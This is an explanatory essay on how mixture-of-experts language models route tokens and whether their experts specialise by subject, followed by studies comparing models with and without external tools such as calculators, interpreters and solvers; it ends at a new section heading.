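Suppose there are four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum, 11.48, gives weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If $k$ is 2, only the first two experts run, and the output is $0.64\,E_1(x) + 0.24\,E_2(x)$. Some designs pick the top two first and apply the softmax only to them, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The next token has its own scores and may go to other experts. Each layer also routes the token again, using its own router and experts. The weights depend on the token, unlike those in the weighted majority algorithm, which depend only on past mistakes.

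A mixture-of-experts network saves computation by running only some of its experts for each token. OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 64 experts per layer and runs eight of them for each token, which takes an eighth of the computation of running all 64. The design doesn't save memory, because all 64 have to stay loaded in case the next token needs them.

Training the router can go wrong. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, observed that the router tends to settle on the same few experts. These get more training, so they improve faster and the router picks them even more often. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty for uneven use. One common form for $n$ experts is

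$$L = n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average softmax weight of expert $i$. If every token had the scores in the example, the first two experts would receive all tokens and the penalty would be $4 \times (0.64 + 0.24) \approx 3.5$. With perfectly even use, each $f_i$ would be 0.5 and each $P_i$ 0.25, so the penalty would be 2. Training minimises the prediction error plus a small multiple of this penalty. The network therefore has a reason to spread tokens across experts that has nothing to do with what the tokens mean.

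### From dividing a task to storing more

*Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) introduced the original design to prevent interference, which arises when one network learns several subtasks and the adjustments for one disturb what it has learned for the others. With separate experts, a mistake leads to adjustments mainly in the experts that handled the case.

To make the experts specialise, they had to change how training measures error. Suppose the right answer is 10, one expert says 8, another says 12, and both have weight one half. The blend is exactly 10, so nothing prompts either expert to improve, although both are wrong. Jacobs and colleagues instead scored each expert on the whole answer. If $d$ is the right answer, $o_i$ the answer of expert $i$ and $p_i$ its weight, the error is

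$$E = \sum_i p_i \,\lVert d - o_i \rVert^2$$

which is 4 in this example. The easiest way to reduce it is for one expert to get the case right and for the router to give that expert the case. (In their experiments they used a refined version that trains the best-fitting expert fastest.)

They tested the idea on recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers, with two acoustic measurements for each recording. The vowels form two pairs that are easy to confuse, and each expert could only draw a straight line between classes. Different experts specialised in different pairs. The mixture classified 90% of the test recordings correctly, no better than an ordinary network, but it needed only about half as many passes through the training data. Whether they started with four experts or eight, only two or three remained in use by the end of training.

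Even in this small problem, Nowlan and Hinton found in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* that the division depended strongly on what information the router received, not just on the task.

By 2017 the aim had become to increase a network's capacity. A larger network can store more of its training data, but in an ordinary network every additional weight also adds computation for every word. Shazeer and colleagues increased the number of experts from 4 to 4,096 but ran only four for each word, which kept the computation per word roughly constant. The largest model had 24% lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word.

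Two features of the newer design make a clear division of labour less likely. The layer again blends the outputs of several experts, so an expert can contribute just part of an answer. The load-balancing loss also keeps every expert in use. In 1991 some experts went unused, which showed that two or three were enough for the task, but in a large network an unused expert wastes memory. Shazeer and colleagues still reported that their experts became "highly specialized based on syntax and semantics", although they had not set out to achieve this.

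### The same experts for every subject

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use different experts for different subjects. They gave three open models (OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B) questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and grouped the subjects into nine domains such as mathematics, biomedicine, and business and law. For each domain and layer, they ranked the experts by average router weight and kept the top six or eight, depending on how many the model runs per token.

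They then compared the sets from different domains by dividing the number of experts that two sets share by the number that appear in either. Two sets of eight that share seven score 7/9, or 0.78. The average was about 0.87 in all three models, whereas two random sets of eight from OLMoE's 64 experts would score around 0.07. They call the experts that consistently rank near the top a "standing committee". It has one to five members per layer, and in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the total weight.

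This overlap seems to refute the idea of one expert per subject, but part of it may come from how the prompts end. By default, the analysis uses the router's weights only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice prompts usually end with the same few words whatever the subject.

They also repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages and again found small committees, but mostly with different members. In the 14 layers listed for both kinds of text, the exam committees have 32 members in total, and only eight of them also belong to the web-text committee of the same layer. An expert that drops out of a committee can still be used often, but membership clearly depends on the kind of text, even if it hardly depends on the exam subject.

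Wang and colleagues tested whether the committees matter by switching them off in one layer at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12% in the layers they highlight, and the model often gave no answer. They acknowledge that they did not compare this with switching off random experts or equally busy ones. Removing any group that supplies half of a layer's output might do similar damage, so the experiment shows that the committees are important but not that they have a special function.

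### Spices and preprocessor directives

An expert could be used for every subject and still have a coherent role within each, such as handling numbers. Lasy and colleagues therefore examined what each expert responds to in OLMoE and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, chosen from tens of thousands or more. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning.

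For each expert, they selected the 20 features that best predict when the router picks it. A language model described each feature in words, and they grouped the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert's features all concerned one subject, they should fall into a single cluster. Twenty features placed at random would occupy about

$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

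clusters. The actual averages were 10.8 for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b, each measured in one late layer. One expert responded both to preprocessor directives in the programming languages C and C++ and to spices and herbs. Another combined medical conditions with electronic components.

Eleven clusters is much closer to the number expected by chance than to one, though the prediction of exactly one may be too strict. With 50 clusters, features for anatomy, diseases and surgery could easily fall into three different ones. An expert that responded to all three would still be a medical expert in the ordinary sense, but this can't explain the herbs.

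Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for such combinations. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. The second reason is load balancing. If training computes the penalty for uneven use of experts over a small batch of text, the batch may contain only a few subjects, so training has to spread each subject over many experts to keep their use even.

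They also tested whether an expert's role can be described in words. One language model wrote a description of each expert from its features, and a second used the description to predict whether the router would pick that expert for a new passage. Perfect predictions would score 1, and always answering yes would score 0.26. The descriptions scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, while lists of each expert's most frequent tokens scored only 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. So the routing is far from random, but even fairly long descriptions leave much of it unexplained.

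### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

An expert is a network with hundreds or thousands of neurons, so it might contain some neurons for medicine and others for code. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for such neurons in six models. They collected nine groups of texts covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. Most of these subjects were covered by both multiple-choice questions and open-ended tasks.

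A neuron with activity $a(t)$ on token $t$ adds $a(t)$ times a fixed vector $w$ to its expert's output, and the layer multiplies this by the expert's router weight $p(t)$. Zhou and colleagues therefore measure a neuron's importance for a set of texts as

$$I = \Big(\sum_t \big[p(t)\,a(t)\big]^2\Big)^{1/2} \lVert w \rVert$$

where $p(t)$ is zero whenever the router does not pick the expert. They split each group of texts in half and selected the most important 6.25% of neurons in each layer, separately for each half. Between two halves of the same group, 58–74% of the selected neurons were the same. Between different groups the figure was 15–24%, and random selection would give about 6%.

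Text format also mattered. Multiple-choice and open-ended texts on the same content shared only about 35% of their neurons on average, far less than two halves of the texts in either format shared with each other. This makes it more plausible that the exam format contributed to the high overlap in the standing-committee study. It also means that "domain" here partly refers to the style of particular datasets.

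Neurons that were important for only one domain were concentrated in a minority of the experts. Typically, 13–23% of a layer's experts contained 66–83% of a given domain's neurons. The router sent these experts a larger share of the tokens in new text from that domain than in text from other domains. The difference was 26 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but only 4 in an older Qwen model.

Zhou and colleagues then deleted the less important half of the neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they used eleven domains to choose which neurons to keep, the model's score on a set of basic Python problems dropped to 4%. When they used only the five domains with open-ended tasks, the model kept the same number of neurons but scored 67%. This is stronger evidence than any comparison of routing patterns, because it shows that particular neurons are necessary for a particular ability.

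### How all three findings can be true

The three studies all examined versions of OLMoE, so the differences can't simply come from the choice of model.

| Study | What it measured in OLMoE | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Overlap between domains of the eight top-ranked experts | 0.87 |
| Lasy and colleagues | Clusters of meaning among the 20 best predictors of an expert | 10.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Extra share of tokens that a domain's own experts receive from it | 13.5 points |

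The first measure covers only the top-ranked experts. If a few experts handle words like "the" and "which", they will rank high in every subject, and any specialists will be among the 56 experts the measure leaves out. Wang and colleagues found that common words and question words repeatedly went to committee members, while technical terms went to many different experts.

The second and third measures can lead to different conclusions about the same expert. Suppose 2% of all text is medical, and an expert receives 20% of medical tokens but only 5% of other tokens. The router is then four times as likely to send it a medical token as a non-medical one. But the medical tokens it receives make up only $0.02 \times 0.20 = 0.004$ of all text, while the other tokens it receives make up $0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.049$, so more than 90% of the tokens it receives are not medical. The expert therefore looks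 like a medical specialist if we measure where medical tokens go, but not if we measure what share of its tokens are medical.

What experts specialise in also depends on the type of input. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (Marsili, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that process both images and text. The internal activity for text grouped mainly by part of speech, but the activity for images grouped by dataset, with medical scans in one region and satellite pictures in another. The colour or position of an image patch explained much less. So in a vision-and-language model, the popular idea that one expert handles medicine may be roughly right for X-rays, but mostly wrong for text.

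### Training experts to work in separable groups

Standard models perform badly if someone who only needs mathematics keeps the mathematics experts and deletes the rest, which should work if the experts divided the work by subject. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a model that allows this kind of deletion, without using subject labels.

The tokens of one document usually concern one subject, and the training method relies on this. During training, the router averages its weights over a whole document and picks a pool of, for example, 32 experts out of 128. It then selects eight experts for each token from this pool. One of the 128 is a shared expert that always runs. Different documents can have different pools, so documents on similar subjects can come to share experts. The pool size varies at random between documents, because a model trained with a single size worked poorly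 with any other.

This conflicts with load balancing if training computes the balancing penalty over only a few documents at a time, because the penalty then spreads each document's tokens across different experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min computed it over many documents together, so that documents using different experts could even out the load.

They trained their model and a standard one on a trillion tokens each. With all experts available, the two performed about equally well, at 42.8% and 42.4% on MMLU. The new model was slightly worse on some other tests, including school mathematics problems (12.0% against 13.9%). The difference appeared when they kept only the experts most relevant to a subject:

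| Experts kept | Drop in the new model | Drop in the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

Random guessing on MMLU scores 25%, so a 15-point drop would remove most of the standard model's margin over guessing. A few example questions were enough to choose the right experts.

Grouping tokens by the experts they used produced groups such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles in the standard model, and health, US politics, and film and music reviews in the new one. The standard model seems to have used the broader balancing calculation too, so small batches can't be the whole reason ordinary training scatters subjects across experts.

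A group of experts from the new model is closer to a specialist solver than a single expert is. With the attention layers and the router, the group can answer questions in its subject without the other experts. But this combination is still a smaller language model, and its skill comes from the same training data.

### Adding an expert later

A catalogue of tools can grow at any time, but the number of experts in a network normally stays fixed after training. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, found a way to add more. They started with an ordinary trained model with 7 billion weights. For each new domain, they attached an expert to a copy of the original and trained it on that domain's data. They then combined all the experts in one network, averaged any shared parts that had diverged during separate training, and trained only the routers on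 a small sample of data from all the domains.

The table gives the scores as they added one expert after another:

| Experts | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Mathematics added | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 |
| Code added | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 |
| Tool use added | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety added | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

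Each expert mostly improved its own domain and did little harm to the earlier additions. But the model's chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7, so it did not keep all of its original abilities.

Replacing an expert also worked. A new code expert, trained on better data and with reinforcement learning, raised the code score from the older expert's 33.4 to 49.9. Chat gained 1.9 points, and the other scores changed by half a point or less. Only the new expert and the routers needed training. The complete model averaged 49.1 across all domains. A single model that repeated the main later stages of training on all the data averaged 50.5, but that approach takes much more compute.

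The experts were less independent than their names suggest. The code score dropped to 19.3 with two of the five experts running and to 16.5 with three, then recovered to 48.5 with four. If the code expert could handle programming on its own, one or two experts should have been enough. The network can gain abilities one at a time, but running so many experts removes most of the savings in computation that the design was meant to provide.

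People also made the important decisions. Morrison and colleagues chose the four domains, collected the data, decided which kinds of training each expert needed and saw that the old code expert could be improved. In the model that learned separable groups, the subjects emerged without labels, but people chose the documents and the training rule. Neither network can detect that it lacks an expert and create one.

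### Models that help to make their own weights

Several other methods give the model itself part of this work. Most of them use adapters, small additions to a network whose original weights stay fixed. In the most common kind, LoRA, a weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, the adapter needs only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Adapters are therefore cheap to train and store, and a model can have many of them.

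In *Self-MoE*, Kang, Karlinsky and colleagues (2024) had a language model write its own training examples for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, starting from a small set of seed examples. They trained one adapter on each area's examples, then added a router that chooses among the adapters. The resulting model scored 6.5 percentage points higher on average than the original. However, people chose the four areas and supplied the seed examples, and the model could, in some sense, already write the material it was trained on.

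*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes notes about what follows from it. A program trains an adapter on these notes, then tests the updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the text. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for notes that lead to good test results. The model therefore learns to write useful training data, which is closer to learning to build a specialist than to being one.

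Before training on the passage, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised the score to 33.5%, and adding notes from a model that had not learned to write them raised it to 39.7%. With SEAL it reached 47.0%, slightly better than with notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. In a second experiment, the model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles from the collection that Chollet published with his definition of intelligence. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%, but the researchers had selected puzzles that were solvable with the right settings.

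Like an agent that builds a chess engine, SEAL needs a verifier. The researchers supplied a set of questions with known answers for this purpose. Repeated updates also damaged what the model had learned from earlier passages. Separate adapters would reduce that problem, but the system would then need a way to choose the right adapter for each new question.

Text-to-LoRA (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) produces an adapter without a separate training run for each task. It uses a second network, trained on several hundred tasks, to turn a written description of a task into an adapter. On tasks the network had not seen, these adapters worked better than a single adapter trained on all the tasks together, but worse than one trained specifically for the task. Its 2026 successor, Doc-to-LoRA, generates an adapter from a document, so that a model can answer questions about the document without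 having it in the context. Both methods produce new weights almost instantly, but the generating network learns what adapters should look like from existing examples, so it is most likely to succeed with tasks that resemble those examples.

A model can also help decide which of its existing experts to improve. Marsili and colleagues compared each expert's row in the router matrix with the model's vocabulary to find the ten best-matching words. They had a model judge whether those words belonged to a given domain, then trained only the experts whose words did. On mathematics, medicine and satellite images, this matched or beat training the whole model, took about a quarter as long and changed 22–47% of the weights. The method finds the relevant experts without any examples from the domain, but training them still requires examples.

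In all these methods, people set up the procedure and the model fills in one part, such as the examples or the choice of experts. An agent running a whole training project could make the remaining decisions itself, but it would do so by writing and running programs, as it does when it builds a chess engine.

### What this means for generality

The two models of Wang, Bhagia and Min were about equally capable as complete systems, although one divided its work largely by word type and the other by subject. A model can therefore divide its work by subject, but it does not need to do so to be general. In a shorter training run, both clearly outperformed an ordinary network that did the same amount of computation per token, so their advantage seems to come mostly from having more weights to store things in. The success of mixture-of-experts models as general systems is poor evidence for Minsky's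 and Drexler's idea that general ability comes from assembling specialists in different subjects.

A mixture-of-experts layer does avoid one weakness of simple delegation, in which a selector returns only one solver's answer. The layer adds several experts' outputs together and passes the result to the next layer. OLMoE can choose among more than four billion sets of eight experts in each layer. It can therefore produce answers that no single expert could, including to questions that combine subjects, such as how to build a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

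For a newly invented board game, though, the router still has the same experts to choose from. The model may play reasonably well by applying what it has learned from other games. If it needs a specialist, a new expert or adapter would be a limited substitute for an engine. An expert performs one fixed calculation per token, while a chess engine can search millions of positions before it chooses a move. To get a solver that can search like that, the model has to call a program outside its network or write one.

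## Tests of models with and without the tools they are given

A model can use an external solver that is far better than anything in its own network, but only if it calls the right program with the right input. Researchers can measure how much the tool helps by running the same model on the same problems with and without it.

### How models came to call tools

GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, got every two-digit sum right in one test, but only about a quarter of four-digit sums and 9% of five-digit sums. In *MRKL Systems* (2022), Karpas, Abend and colleagues proposed leaving such work to separate modules. Their router sends each request to a calculator, a currency converter, a database or another module, or to a general language model if none of these fits.

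The router also has to extract the numbers and the operation from the sentence, because a calculator can't process text. Karpas and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters to do this, using only single-digit sums. With the calculator attached, it got practically every sum right for numbers of up to nine digits, because copying long numbers is much easier than adding them.

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) used a code interpreter instead. They showed a model a few word problems solved as short programs. The model then wrote a program for each new problem, and the interpreter ran it. In one problem, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a shop. A correct program computes `200 - (93 + 39) + 6`, and the interpreter returns 74. A model that reasoned in words subtracted the six returned loaves and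 got 62. Its arithmetic was correct, so an interpreter would have helped only if writing a program had led the model to set up the problem differently.

In both of these designs, people arranged when the tool would run. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a model learn this from its own predictions. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and five tools, including a calculator, a calendar and a search engine for Wikipedia. GPT-J first inserted possible tool calls into ordinary web text. A program ran each call and kept it only if the result made the following text easier to predict. If $L^-$ is the prediction error without the result and $L^+$ the error with it, a call survived when

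$$L^- - L^+ \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold chosen for each tool. Suppose a sentence is about to state the length of the Nile, and the model gives the right figure a probability of 10%. If the tool's answer raises this to 80%, the error $-\ln p$ falls from 2.30 to 0.22, a reduction of 2.08. (The real calculation averages over several tokens.) In a sentence about 85 hospital patients, or 23% of some group, GPT-J proposed dividing 85 by 23. That call scored −0.02, since the quotient had nothing to do with the rest of the sentence.

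Schick and colleagues then trained GPT-J on the text that included the calls they had kept. The method was inefficient, since more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls. It also trained the model to predict text, which is not quite the same as training it to solve problems.

Later work trains models on the problems themselves. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) first trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on worked solutions in which code replaced hand calculations. They then used reinforcement learning, letting the model run code while it worked on a problem and see the output or error message. The reward was 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one, with nothing added for using code. By the end of training, nearly 98% of responses contained code, and the average response had shrunk from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000.

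### The same model with and without tools

Schick and colleagues made the cleanest of these comparisons. They tested one trained model twice, and the second time they simply blocked the marker that opens a tool call. The other studies also changed the prompt or the training:

| Study and model | Test | Without tool | With tool | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schick and colleagues, GPT-J | SVAMP, short word problems | 6.3% | 29.4% | Nothing |
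| Gao and colleagues, Codex | GSM8K, school word problems | 65.6% | 72.0% | Examples in the prompt |
| Gao and colleagues, Codex | The same with large numbers | 23.1% | 61.2% | Examples in the prompt |
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024, competition problems | 40.0% | 67.0% | Training examples and length |
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2025 | 36.7% | 49.3% | Training examples and length |

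The two tests of Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, help separate arithmetic errors from other errors. For the harder version, Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each problem with a random one of up to seven digits. When Codex reasoned in words, it lost about two thirds of its score. In 16 of 25 cases they checked, its reasoning was nearly the same as before, so the errors came mostly from calculation. With the Python interpreter, its score still dropped by 11 points, which arithmetic can't explain because Python adds large numbers as reliably as small ones.

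Feng and colleagues trained the model without tools for longer, 1,080 steps against 400, so extra training can't explain why the model with tools did better. Most of the gain came from practice with the interpreter rather than from access alone. Before reinforcement learning, the model that could run code scored 40.9% and 34.5% on the two years' problems, about the same as the fully trained model without the interpreter.

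Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, asked which problems a model could solve at all. They gave Qwen3-8B, another open model, 256 attempts at each of 512 very hard competition problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The version with a Python interpreter solved 15.4% of the problems that the version without it failed on every time, measured as a share of the whole set, and it lost 1.8%. That is roughly 79 problems gained and 9 lost. This is a generous standard, because a problem that the model solves only once in a hundred attempts has a 92% chance of counting as solved:

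$$1 - 0.99^{256} \approx 0.92$$

The version with tools was also trained with reinforcement learning, but the version without tools in this comparison was not. That difference may matter less here than it seems, because earlier studies found that such training improves a text-only model's first attempt but adds little or nothing when the model gets hundreds of attempts. Still, a text-only model trained with reinforcement learning would have been a better comparison.

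The interpreter was useful even where there was little to compute. Lin and Xu had another language model rate how well each problem could be solved by a standard algorithm. On the least algorithmic problems, the version with tools still scored about 9 points higher. The interpreter can help a model find a method as well as carry it out. In one example, the model guessed an answer from a simple case, used the interpreter to check the guess numerically on other cases, and then looked for a proof.

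These experiments used fairly small or old models. A stronger model needs less help with arithmetic, and its scores on the standard tests may already be too high to show a gain from tools. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. A better tool could raise that score by at most two points, although removing tools could still show how much the model depends on them.

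### Letting the model choose the solver

A comparison from September 2026 gave a model several exact solvers. Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, ran Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a credit card. The test had 100 questions, a quarter of them from each of four types. The solvers could do arithmetic, algebra and logical deduction, while word problems needed the language model. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

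| Who calls the solvers | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic | Word problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (model alone) | 48 | 40 | 53 | 8 | 37.3 |
| The model | 95 | 76 | 59 | 5 | 58.7 |
| A separate router | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 78.0 |

The router is a small program that picks a solver based on the pattern of numbers, names and words such as "if" in a question, without using the model. Since the solvers were the same, the failures in the second row came from how the model used them. On logic questions, the model often didn't call the logic engine, and its score of 59% is not far above guessing yes or no. On algebra, it often wrote calls that the solver couldn't read.

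Sadhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the second and third rows to routing. This is only part of the explanation, because in the router's version ordinary code also extracted the equation or the facts from each question, whereas the model had to write these inputs itself. The description of the logic tool given to the model also named its input just "answer", which probably made the tool harder to use. The four types of question were easy enough to tell apart that a set of handwritten rules also sorted them perfectly, so the router's success is weak evidence that it could sort questions phrased in an unexpected way.

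The biggest remaining improvement came from letting the model write longer answers, without a tool. The limit had been 30 tokens per answer, too few to work through a word problem. Raising it to 512 increased the score on word problems from 12% to 93%, and the overall score to 98.3%. On this hardware, though, a word problem then took more than two minutes, while other types of problem took about a hundredth of a second or less each.

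### Chess without an engine

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 positions that each have a single best move according to Stockfish, a chess engine. In the second version, from October 2026, the only tool models have is one for submitting their chosen move. They can use up to a million tokens for thinking but have no chess engine or code interpreter, so the score reflects what they can do unaided.

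At the launch in December 2025, the best model found fewer than 40% of the moves. Models have since become much stronger at chess. Five human players tried about 20 positions each. The best two, rated 2400 and 2035, both found 15 of their 20 moves, but a player rated 2265 found only half. These scores are rough because each player tried so few positions.

Epoch AI took the answers to the chess puzzles from Stockfish, so a model with access to Stockfish would get almost all of them right, and the test would hardly measure its chess skill. If the model had a code interpreter, the puzzles would partly test programming.

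### What theorems about tools assume

Lin and Xu also proved two theorems about what tools add. The first concerns a problem whose solution requires a random string of $m$ bits that only the tool can supply. A model without the tool has to guess it. If $y$ is a complete solution containing the string, then

$$P_{\text{text}}(y) = P_{\text{tool}}(y) \cdot 2^{-m}$$

For a string of 20 bits, the model without the tool is already about a million times less likely to produce the solution. The proof is sound for this case, but the tool is indispensable only because the proof assumes that nobody can work out the string by reasoning. A model can work out sums and chess moves in words, though slowly and with a risk of mistakes.

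The second theorem is closer to practice because it limits the number of tokens. A Python loop of a few dozen tokens can check a property of every number up to ten million. Doing the same in words takes at least ten million tokens, and Lin and Xu allowed their models 16,384. For any token limit, some problems are so large that only the model with an interpreter can finish them.

The theorem requires only that the model has some chance, however small, of writing the right program. Any network that picks tokens with a softmax has some chance of writing any short program, so even an untrained network attached to an interpreter would satisfy the condition. Levin's search procedure has the same gap, since its performance depends on how likely the searcher is to produce the right program. The proof also assumes that a tool can't hurt performance, because a model can always decline to use it. But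 in the paper's experiment, the model with the interpreter failed on some problems that the model without it had solved.

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, studied a simpler kind of delegation, looking up facts. A network with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each can be in at most $2^{bP}$ different states, and it needs a different state for every set of facts that it might have to store. If there are $N$ people, and attribute $a$ can take $|V_a|$ values, then

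$$P \ge \frac{N}{b} \sum_a \log_2 |V_a|$$

Each of their artificial people had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, which comes to about 31 bits per person. Trained networks seem to store around 2 bits per parameter, so each person should need about 16 parameters, or 4 per fact. In their experiments, small networks needed about 8 parameters to memorise each fact.

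A network that can query a database only has to recognise which attribute the question is about and copy the name into a query. Houliston and colleagues proved that a transformer of at most eight blocks can do this, and that its size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of people. Their experiments also showed, beyond what the proof covers, that networks trained to use the database with fewer than about 1,000 facts memorised the facts anyway and did badly on a new database. Above that number, they learned the general rule for writing queries, and adding more facts no longer required a larger network.

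Storing facts outside the network also preserved the model's existing abilities. When Houliston and colleagues trained existing language models to memorise thousands of facts, the models got worse at an unrelated test of choosing the most plausible ending for a text, and the small models declined most. Models trained to query an external store of facts scored almost the same as before.

The theorem assumes that the database is correct and complete and that every question has one of a few fixed forms. It shows that a suitable network exists, but training might not find it. Within those limits, it is a strong argument for keeping facts outside the network. It applies less to chess, where no database could hold every position and the system has to calculate the answer.

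### Why a perfect solver is not enough

Delegation succeeds only if several steps all go right. Suppose that a model recognises in 95% of cases that it should call a solver, states the problem correctly in 90%, and reads the answer correctly in 97%, and that the solver never makes a mistake. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 1.0 \times 0.97 \approx 0.83$$

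If the solver were right only 90% of the time, the overall success rate would be 75%. A perfect solver would raise it by eight points to 83%, and the remaining 17 points of failure come from the model's own errors.

The steps probably aren't independent, since a confusingly worded problem is harder both to recognise and to state. This dependence can only move the result between 0.82 and 0.90. It is 0.82 if the failures never fall on the same problem, because they then add up to 18%, and 0.90 if they overlap as much as possible, because then only the largest failure rate counts. The model may also solve some problems by itself when it fails to call the solver. If it solved 30% of those, the total would rise by 1.5 points.

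The first step can fail far more often than in this example. Schick and colleagues trained a version of GPT-J that called a tool on only 8.5% of questions in one general-knowledge test when it always chose its most likely next token. They then let it make a call whenever the marker that opens a tool call was among its ten most likely tokens. It called a tool on every question, and its score rose from 19.3% to 26.3%. More calls don't always help. Lin and Xu changed their model's training so that it would run code earlier, which more than doubled the number of calls per problem, but its accuracy stayed the same.

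When there are many tools, the model also has to find the right one. Xu and colleagues describe several methods that search a catalogue for the model. One of them, ToolDreamer, generates a description of an ideal tool for the task, then looks for the most similar real tool. The same problem arises with skills, which are reusable folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load for a class of tasks. The harness shows the model only each skill's name and a short description, and the model has to use these to choose which one to open.

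*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure how much worse agents do when they have to find the right skills themselves. Each agent attempts the same task with no skills, with skills a person has picked for the task, and with a whole library to choose from. Dong and colleagues published the design in November 2026, before their runs were complete, so the figures in this example are invented. If agents scored 40%, 60% and 50% in the three conditions, the hand-picked skills would add 20 points, and agents choosing from the library would get only half of that gain. An earlier benchmark, SkillsBench, compared hand-picked skills with none, so it didn't measure the effect of searching. SkillBuffBench covers 11 models in four harnesses but so far only four tasks, all from materials science and biology, so its first results may not carry over to other fields.

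Once the model has found the right tool, it has to state the problem in a form that the tool accepts. In the calculator experiment of Karpas and colleagues, every wrong answer came from this step. A model trained on sums written in digits almost always passed the right input for new sums in digits, but its accuracy fell to 16% when the numbers were spelled out in words. Writing a program is a more flexible way to state a problem, but the model can still write the wrong program. When Phi-4-mini wrote Python programs for the questions of Sadhu and colleagues, it got 88% of the word problems right but only 16% of the logic questions, because it struggled to turn rules in English into code. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an interpreter runs a program whether or not it is correct.

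A wrong statement can be hard to notice. In one word problem, Allan has 40 cannoli and twice as many ears of corn. He buys 60 more cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". The expected total is 200, which is correct if he buys 40 fewer ears than the 60 cannoli he has just bought, or 20. Phi-4-mini instead subtracted 40 from the 100 cannoli he now has, which gives 60 ears bought and a total of 240. The problem is ambiguous and the arithmetic is correct on either reading, so a calculator would also have given 240.

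Real solvers aren't perfect either. The search engine in the Toolformer experiments often returned passages that had little to do with the question, and the model couldn't rephrase its query and try again. A system can also misread a result that contains the answer. Sadhu and colleagues at one stage added a program to extract final answers from the model's text. It had been built to find numbers, and on logic questions it replaced yes and no with stray numbers from the reasoning, which lowered the score from 64% to 37%.

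These errors accumulate when a task needs several calls in a row. With a success rate of 0.83 per call, ten calls all succeed only about 15% of the time. If the agent noticed every failure and could retry once with the same chance of success, each call would succeed 97% of the time and all ten about 74% of the time. But a second attempt doesn't always have the same chance as the first. When Sadhu and colleagues gave the cannoli problem to a different model, trained specially for mathematics, it also answered 240.

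## Tests of tools and skills that agents write for themselves

An agent that can write and run programs can write a function for a recurring kind of problem, or a skill with instructions for it, and reuse it later. To test whether this helps, researchers compare the same agent with and without the functions or skills it wrote, and often also with ones written by people.

### The first tool makers

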